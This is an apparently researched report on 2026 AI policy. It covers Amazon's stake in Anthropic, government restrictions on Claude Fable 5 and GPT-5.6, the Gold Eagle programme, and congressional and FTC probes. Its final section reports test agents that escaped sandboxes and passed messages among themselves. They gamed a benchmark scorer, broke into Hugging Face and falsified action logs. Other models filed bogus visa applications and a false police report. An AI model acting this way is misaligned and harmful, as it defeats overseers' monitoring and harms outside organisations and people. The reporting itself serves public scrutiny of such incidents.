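Amazon could own up to 23.6 per cent of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, but it has chosen not to waive a 12 per cent ownership cap that limits conversion. Its shares also carry no votes. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses the majority of the board. Amazon therefore cannot use its shares to make Anthropic delay a model or change its safeguards.

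Amazon's commercial ties to Anthropic are at least as important as its shares. The company rents chips to Anthropic and sells Claude to businesses through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the fee was about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, or $351 million in total.

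Amazon is also an Anthropic customer and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. It works for the government too, and federal agencies first adopted Claude partly through its cloud. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that the resulting conflicts of interest are difficult to foresee or reduce.

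### What Amazon stood to gain and lose

Amazon had a great deal to lose as a shareholder in Anthropic. A week before Jassy's calls, Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's stake at $135 billion to $160 billion, based on Anthropic's latest valuation of $965 billion. If the government's action had cut that valuation by a tenth, Amazon would have lost $13.5 billion to $16 billion on paper, roughly as much as it was then known to have invested. Amazon had reported $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter, so a lower valuation would also have reduced its published profits.

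Amazon's cloud business was better protected. Anthropic has to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years "regardless of actual usage", so a short shutdown would not reduce that minimum. Amazon lost the chance to sell Fable 5 but could keep selling Anthropic's other models, which stayed online.

The possible gains were small by comparison. Some customers might have switched to Nova, but they could as easily have moved to an older Claude model or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Amazon may have gained some goodwill in Washington by reporting the problem, though that is hard to value. Amazon also avoided the risk that officials would later discover it had known about the jailbreak and kept quiet.

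Anthropic's shareholders eventually did well, as the company went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, more than 50% higher than in May. Jassy could not have known this on 11 June. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares, and any serious dispute with the government could have delayed the sale.

### Why Amazon may have told officials

Amazon may have reported the jailbreak because it felt obliged to, but it had no obvious legal duty to do so. California's SB 53 covers only incidents involving a developer's own models, and Trump's June order places no duty on investors. Government contracts can require suppliers to report breaches of their own systems, but Amazon's researchers had found a weakness during a test, and there is no sign that anyone had used it against Amazon.

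Amazon may still have felt a moral duty. Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the maker first and allow time for a fix, often several weeks or months, before telling anyone else. Amazon did tell Anthropic first, but Jassy spoke to officials only two days after the model's release. However, the usual delay is mainly meant to keep a flaw from attackers, and telling officials privately does not expose it the way publishing it would.

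Legal and commercial caution better explains the speed. Suppose a criminal had used Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud to attack a hospital, and investigators had learned that Amazon already knew how to get past the safeguards. Amazon would have had to explain its silence to regulators, the hospital's lawyers and its government customers. Amazon could have limited this risk by withholding Fable 5 from its cloud until Anthropic fixed the problem, but customers could still have used the model directly through Anthropic, and Amazon would still have known about the danger.

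Rivalry is a less convincing explanation, because Amazon stood to lose far more from harm to Anthropic than it was likely to gain through Nova. Sources familiar with Amazon also say Jassy warned Bessent about every lab's models, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to damage one competitor. However, this account comes from Amazon's side, and a written record of the calls might show a different emphasis.

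Herrera and Nolan write that the crackdown happened "almost by accident". This may be true of the timing, since Jassy had not arranged the first call to discuss Fable 5. It does not explain why he mentioned the jailbreak or why he then chose to take it to Bessent. The reporters thought he almost certainly knew about the administration's conflict with Anthropic. He therefore had reason to expect officials to treat the warning as more than a technical matter, even if he could not have predicted an export order.

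Amazon most likely wanted to protect itself and misjudged how officials would respond. That would fit its financial interest in Anthropic and its silence afterwards.

### Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

The other large investors faced a similar conflict of interest in the Pentagon dispute. Google owned part of Anthropic but was also a military supplier, and by late February it had accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic refused. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with Gemini, the added revenue could offset some of Google's losses on its Anthropic stake. Microsoft was in a comparable position because it owned part of OpenAI, which agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems on the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude.

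More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic hours after it sued, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Sues Pentagon Over "Supply Chain Risk" Blacklist*. They argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract if it disliked the terms, and that punishing a leading American lab would harm US competitiveness. The brief did not represent their employers' views. Much of the industry's own opposition came through trade associations, which can criticise a major customer without any one member having to do so alone.

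The cloud companies also kept selling Claude to customers outside the Pentagon. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so at least $30 billion of the $35 billion must have come in the first nine months of 2026. If 44 per cent of that $30 billion came through the cloud companies, they sold more than $13 billion of Anthropic's services while Anthropic was mostly excluded from Pentagon work.

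In November, eight weeks after the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought more Anthropic stock in a $26 billion private placement (a sale of shares to chosen investors) alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia each bought about $10 billion of the shares, according to Lichtenberg and to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Nvidia's chips run many of the data centres that Anthropic rents, so Nvidia gains from Anthropic's growth as both an investor and a supplier.

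Hegseth's February ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic" would have made these purchases very risky for a company with Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban, so the investors could treat the exclusion as a limit on Anthropic's military sales rather than a reason to avoid the company.

### The FTC's report on AI partnerships

The Federal Trade Commission had studied these relationships well before the Fable 5 dispute. In January 2025 its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that, besides equity, the cloud companies had received rights to a share of the labs' revenue and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to have exclusive terms. In return for the investment, the labs had promised to spend much of it on their investors' cloud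 services.

The staff also found that the partnerships could give cloud companies confidential technical and business information. They worried that a lab might find it hard to change providers, and that smaller developers might struggle to get computing power and skilled engineers. The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

Anthropic has since become less tied to its first two partners, because it signed a cloud agreement with Microsoft in November 2025 and now sells Claude through all three large clouds. But it depends on the clouds as a group much more than before. Its minimum commitments to Amazon and Google alone average about $28 billion a year while both contracts run, which is six times its 2025 revenue.

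In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, may learn things about its operations that help their own models, and may give scarce computing power to competitors they have invested in. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry as chair, told Axios in November that the cloud companies' stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

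The events of June do not exactly match the commission's concerns. Fable 5 was publicly available, so Amazon's researchers did not need an investor's privileged information to find the jailbreak. Jassy also did not need a vote or a board seat to affect what Anthropic could sell. He had access to senior officials, who had reason to take him seriously because his company knew the technology and had invested so much in Anthropic. A rival with no stake would probably have seemed less credible. Stricter rules on investors' rights would not prevent a similar episode, and a rule that stopped partners from reporting dangers to the government could do more harm than good. It would be more useful for officials to test such a report themselves before acting on it.

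### What Anthropic tells shareholders about government action

Four days after the export order, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the problem was the government's ability to shut the company down. Anthropic had to address this risk when it applied to sell shares, because American securities law requires a company to tell buyers about the main risks to its business.

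The public version of the filing appeared on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic devoted about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages to risks, including a possible threat to humanity from AI itself. The company warns of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute, however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay buying Claude, choose another supplier or demand extra protection in their contracts. This risk extends beyond lost military sales, because a bank with no defence business might still hesitate to depend on a supplier that the government calls a security risk.

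*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) describes an earlier version of the prospectus that Reuters had seen. In it, Anthropic told investors that Trump's February order and the designation might cause it to lose material revenue. Anthropic also described the June export order and warned that similar actions could follow.

Anthropic also warns investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could affect how the authorities treat it, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that relays Politico's reporting. The company does not name Trump. The risks it lists are investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff. The visa risk is serious for a lab with many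 foreign-born employees.

Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, since it is harder for shareholders to claim that a company hid a danger it warned them about. The fact that a risk is listed is therefore poor evidence that it is likely. But the warnings about Pentagon exclusion and export controls are more informative than most, because they describe things that had already happened to Anthropic within the past year.

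So far the financial damage looks limited. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which began the day after Lutnick lifted the export order. thezvi considered this growth slow by the company's standards and attributed that mainly to stronger competition and disappointing models. The figure doesn't show how much Anthropic would have earned without the government's actions, but it makes a severe loss of commercial customers unlikely.

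A longer shutdown would be more dangerous, because Anthropic's largest costs would continue while its sales fell. It owes cloud companies around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It could survive a few weeks without its best model, or a long court case over one customer, but not a lasting loss of most of its revenue.

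At least one investor left Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This had little effect on Anthropic's finances, since the company raised $65 billion from other investors in May. But the firm's ties to the President's family might have made it a useful ally in Washington, and its withdrawal may have discouraged other investors who valued good relations with the administration.

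Most investors accepted the political risk. Buyers asked for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, and the company set the price at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. By the time the offering closed on 20 November, it covered 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at that price (Anthropic, 2026). The valuation of about $1.5 trillion was well below the $2 trillion the company had been seeking in September, but a sharp fall in technology shares since then may explain the difference better than fear of the government does.

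## The limited release of GPT-5.6 and the White House's say over early users

Two weeks after Lutnick's order took Claude Fable 5 offline, OpenAI released its most capable models to only a small group of customers. It had planned to release them to the public that day but agreed to a delay when White House officials asked for one, though no agency had ordered it.

### The request and the preview

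GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most powerful. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the National Cyber Director, wanted OpenAI to start with a small set of partners approved by the government, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios said this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

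Altman told staff about the request in a question-and-answer session on 24 June and in a memo that The Information, a technology news site, reported the next day. He wrote that the government was "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (quoted in Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*). He added that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later".

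OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick called Altman. Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays The Information's reporting. Axios' source said, more mildly, that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. On either account, OpenAI could not assume that satisfying two White House offices was enough. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

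The preview began on Friday 26 June. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners got access through Amazon's Bedrock service, while *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says about 20 organisations were approved overall. OpenAI did not name them. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI said it shared names with the government, which gave feedback. None of these accounts mentions a customer that officials turned down, so it is hard to tell how much the feedback changed the list.

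OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Sol also found flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the code underlying Google's Chrome browser, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The officials' comparison with Mythos therefore had some basis, although OpenAI thought Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. The company said it had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks.

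The same post cited remaining uncertainty about misuse as one reason for a "phased release", which makes the delay sound partly like OpenAI's own choice. Altman was blunter on X, where he called the limited preview "bad news". He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported.

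### Requests from officials who can also issue orders

The public accounts of the request cite no statute. Officials did not need one to make a request that a company may decline. Neither White House office has the power to block a product. Trump's June order did not provide for keeping a model from the public once early partners had it, and the framework for carrying out the order did not exist yet.

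Lutnick could have sent OpenAI an export order like the one he had sent Anthropic twelve days before his call with Altman. That would probably have forced OpenAI to switch off GPT-5.6 for everyone too, unless it could check its users' nationality. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public, so it was a bad time to fight the government. Waiting a couple of weeks would do the company much less harm, even if its lawyers thought an export order would eventually fail in court.

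OpenAI could work out the risk of export controls from what had happened to Anthropic, so Lutnick did not need to make a threat. There is no public evidence that he mentioned export controls to Altman. Kessler, the export control chief, made the connection openly in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew what tools his bureau had.

A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. Legion LegalTech could sue over the Fable 5 restrictions because Lutnick had issued a written order under a named law. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have had trouble suing the government, because OpenAI had formally made the decision to limit the release.

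Five Democratic senators raised this problem in a letter of 3 August 2026 to Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and other officials. They asked what legal authority the administration relied on when it told a developer, formally or informally, to modify a model or face possible export controls. They also asked how officials recorded such demands under public records and administrative procedure laws, and what appeal was open to a company that disagreed. The senators wanted answers within 30 days.

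Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House on such questions in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A policy adviser who works with major labs said the labs seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, did publicly ask for a formal process and objected to "a one-off license process" for each release.

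### The public release on 9 July

While the preview ran, CAISI carried out more tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that the models would go on general release that Thursday. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company the "green light" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

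A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct, but *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders. A company that delays a launch at officials' request and resumes it after hearing from them is acting as if it needs permission.

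OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and said OpenAI had made "many changes" along the way, but did not say what they were. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly.

### Reports that the White House was choosing users

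On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest frontier models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said future limited releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. That would cover Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for its cybersecurity model.

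The White House told CNBC that it does not approve releases and that all testing and meetings are voluntary. Altman's memo is good evidence against this for GPT-5.6, because he was explaining the process to his own staff and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role. The claim about all future models is less certain because it depends on anonymous sources describing plans.

The government's say over early users predates both the June order and GPT-5.6. It grew out of voluntary consultation by Anthropic, whose list of Glasswing partners officials reviewed in the spring. In May, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House had cited security concerns in rejecting Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations. The government's role then extended to OpenAI. CNBC's statement that the labs had made decisions about early users themselves "until now" overlooks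 the earlier reviews of Anthropic's plans.

By early September, companies were competing for a place among the "trusted partners" who get models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Early access has commercial value as well as security value, because a bank that gets a better model two weeks before its competitors may use it to write better software.

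### Gold Eagle

CNBC's source also said that under a new cybersecurity programme, the White House would decide which companies could use new models. The programme was Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had called for in his June order, and it launched on 14 July.

Gold Eagle's government members are the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They work with open-source software groups and companies that run critical infrastructure, which the administration did not name. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, a senior White House official told reporters that the programme would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws. The Pentagon was a member of the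 programme while it was excluding Anthropic as a security risk.

Gold Eagle is supposed to gather and rank reports of flaws. If ten companies scan the same open-source program, for example, Gold Eagle could keep the program's volunteer maintainers from receiving ten versions of the same report. CPO Magazine reported that the work would run on a platform called VINCE, developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. SC Media noted that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the reports, which would be very useful to an attacker.

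The programme has no statute of its own. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to section 2(d) of the June order and describes industry's part as voluntary. The White House (2026) said the programme used "existing authorities and resources" and did not mention approving users of AI models. The order's provision on choosing early partners is in section 3, which covers reviews of new models, so CNBC's source may have confused the programme with that provision. The roles could still overlap, because officials who decide which companies should scan for flaws with an unreleased model are also deciding who gets to use it.

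A month after the programme's launch, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle had achieved by December 2026. In late November, hackers broke into systems at several agencies, including the FBI and the Treasury, which the June order had put in charge of setting up the clearinghouse. Trump also fired the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, for lacking cybersecurity credentials and replaced him with Unilever's former cybersecurity chief, Kirsten Davies, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. Cairncross's office had helped set up Gold Eagle and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. It is not publicly known whether the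 attackers used the kind of software flaws Gold Eagle handles, so the breaches do not show that the programme failed.

### The argument over unwritten licensing

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules" since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from laws written for other purposes. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, although no single step did.

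The argument for a limited release, as with Project Glasswing, is that it gives defenders a head start on attackers. This depends on choosing the right early users, and neither OpenAI nor the government has published the list. OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from other defenders. The delay also left only thirteen days for repairs, so it was probably more useful for testing GPT-5.6's safeguards than for fixing other people's software.

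The main complaint about opacity grew stronger in August, when the administration completed its framework for reviewing models but decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to Politico's reporting in Fortune (2026). In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called on the administration to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

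Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping some of the tests secret. Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that labs might "game" any benchmarks regulators used. But the government could publish its deadlines, the names of the responsible officials and a way to appeal without revealing the tests.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials accepting the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart as a trusted partner before an election. Wiles said in May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). There is no public evidence that officials chose GPT-5.6's early users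 for political reasons, but an outsider could not check without knowing who the users were and what standard officials had applied.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the new approach was far more damaging to AI than anything Biden had attempted, including export controls on chips and model weights. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed. He said this had resulted in an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and an "almost complete moratorium on new releases".

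Khan's comparison is fair for releases inside the United States, though he was defending his own side's record. Biden's reporting rule did not let officials stop a launch, and labs could tell in advance from its published threshold whether it covered them. The word "moratorium" seems less accurate in hindsight. When Khan spoke, Fable 5 was offline and GPT-5.6 was restricted, but the public could use both within two weeks.

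### Chinese competition

Sacks changed his emphasis during June. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reported that on 13 June he accused Anthropic of recklessness in releasing Fable 5. After the request to OpenAI, he wrote that Trump had chosen a pro-innovation strategy for the AI race and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." He was now criticising a policy whose first use he had defended, though the two positions are compatible if he considered Fable 5's jailbreak an unusual failure.

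Sacks went further on 17 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to CNBC, the model had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. He called this "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He argued that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

The thirteen-day delay cannot explain Kimi K3, because Moonshot must have been developing it for much longer. Sacks's warning makes more sense as a prediction about what happens if every new American model has to wait. Labs improve their models partly by racing to overtake each other, as Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios. Restricting an American model also gives less protection if attackers can use a Chinese model that does the same things. In that case, it is also more urgent for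 defenders to get the best American models early.

Unpredictable access may do more harm than delays. The five senators warned that customers would hedge by adopting Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without notice. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the Fable 5 order, though shares can rise for many reasons. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, agreed in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. He also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

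### What OpenAI and Anthropic each got

Anthropic left Fable 5 online past the government's deadline on 12 June, though people close to the two sides disagree about how much opportunity it had to respond. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 before launching it.

| | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | Anthropic: Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Before release | Three days after release |
| Form | A request from two White House offices | An export order from the Commerce Department |
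| Delay or interruption | 13 days with a small group of users | 18 days with no users |
| Changes made | "Many changes", not described | A new classifier and a list of commitments |
| Legal threat afterwards | None stated | Commerce may reimpose the controls |

OpenAI did better in most respects. It kept its first customers, avoided a public accusation that its product was dangerous, and did not have to withdraw a model people were already using. But the difference in time was only five days, and Fable 5 was available to the public again eight days before GPT-5.6 was.

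Factors other than compliance probably also contributed to OpenAI's easier treatment. OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials since before the Fable 5 shutdown, nobody had reported a jailbreak to the White House, and it had no lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic had also told the government about Fable 5 in advance, but that had not protected it.

Anthropic received a letter stating what it had agreed to and what could bring the restrictions back. OpenAI has not said what it changed to satisfy officials, so a smaller lab preparing its first model of this class cannot learn from the GPT-5.6 case what officials will ask it to do.

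## The 2026 agent break-ins and the federal investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Officials responded with letters, a hearing and demands for documents. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Claude Fable 5 within a day of hearing about a jailbreak, although nobody had publicly linked the jailbreak to an attack.

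### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, computing environments without open access to the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's 26 August incident report, the agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a service that supplied their software packages. From 8 July they also exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet, where they looked for material related to their test.

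Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might host it. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into its systems using login details already exposed online and flaws in the company's software. They ran code on 41 of the units that process its datasets, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and some internal data. They went from a single processing unit to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

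An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, days after OpenAI began selling it to the public. The version in the test ran without the public version's full safeguards, which OpenAI says would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an independent group that measures what AI agents can do, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR accepted no payment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. The researchers' report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's.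 They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had worked out how to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, whereas earlier accounts had described a search for the answers themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

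The agents' lack of any wish to do damage would matter in a criminal case, but it is not very reassuring, because they did serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, a good test score. Any lab that trains models to score well could face the same problem. The agents also falsified some of the records of their actions, which developers rely on to notice when an agent misbehaves. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

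### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking out of their test environments several weeks before the attack. The table follows the company's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using message boards in July |
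| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the package service | OpenAI shut down the service, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
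| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI stopped the test, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face caught the attack, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew it was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection.

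Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later accused OpenAI of knowing about "rogue behavior" and letting the tests continue anyway. The company's chronology largely supports this for late June, when staff knew that agents were probing the internal network and did not stop the test. The charge is less fair for July, because OpenAI shut down the service and tried to fix it. No public evidence shows that anyone at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI says the leaders who handle such incidents had not understood how important the message board was, and it accepts that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

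The independent investigation cannot settle what OpenAI knew. It mainly covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant, and METR did not review the company's own inquiry. Hawley also complained that the researchers could not question the internal model, which was involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had removed important details. METR said the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents and expects that those investigations could take weeks or months.

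### Other break-ins and the government websites

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Other technology companies have also disclosed that agents exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

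In late September OpenAI revealed that its models had also interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the models had seen only public information and had not compromised the agencies' systems (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Altman said the Hugging Face attack was still the most serious case the company had seen.

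In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July. These incidents did little lasting damage, but they involved the government's own websites, and the false report could have sent armed officers to an innocent person's home.

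### Congress begins asking questions

The first formal questions came from Democrats, who were in the minority and could not force a reply. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Hawley had more influence because he chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. On 9 September he sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers and internal records by 1 October. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI referred both senators to its investigation and published report (Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question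 OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The invitation was not a subpoena, so Altman was free to refuse. Hawley used the hearing to promote a planned bill that would make developers pay for damage their agents cause. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that this put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

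By December the inquiry had produced a hearing and a proposal, but no penalty or new law. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January. CBS News reported in *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* that Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will chair the full committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks. She may not, however, pursue Hawley's questions about what OpenAI knew.

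### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On the day of Hawley's hearing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had taken its first steps before the Hugging Face disclosure, and the later incidents gave it more to examine. According to an unnamed source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the FTC was looking for unfair or deceptive practices and would probably consider harm from rogue AI systems.

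Unlike a senator writing a letter, the FTC can compel companies to respond. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for records on safety incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not say whether OpenAI was among them.

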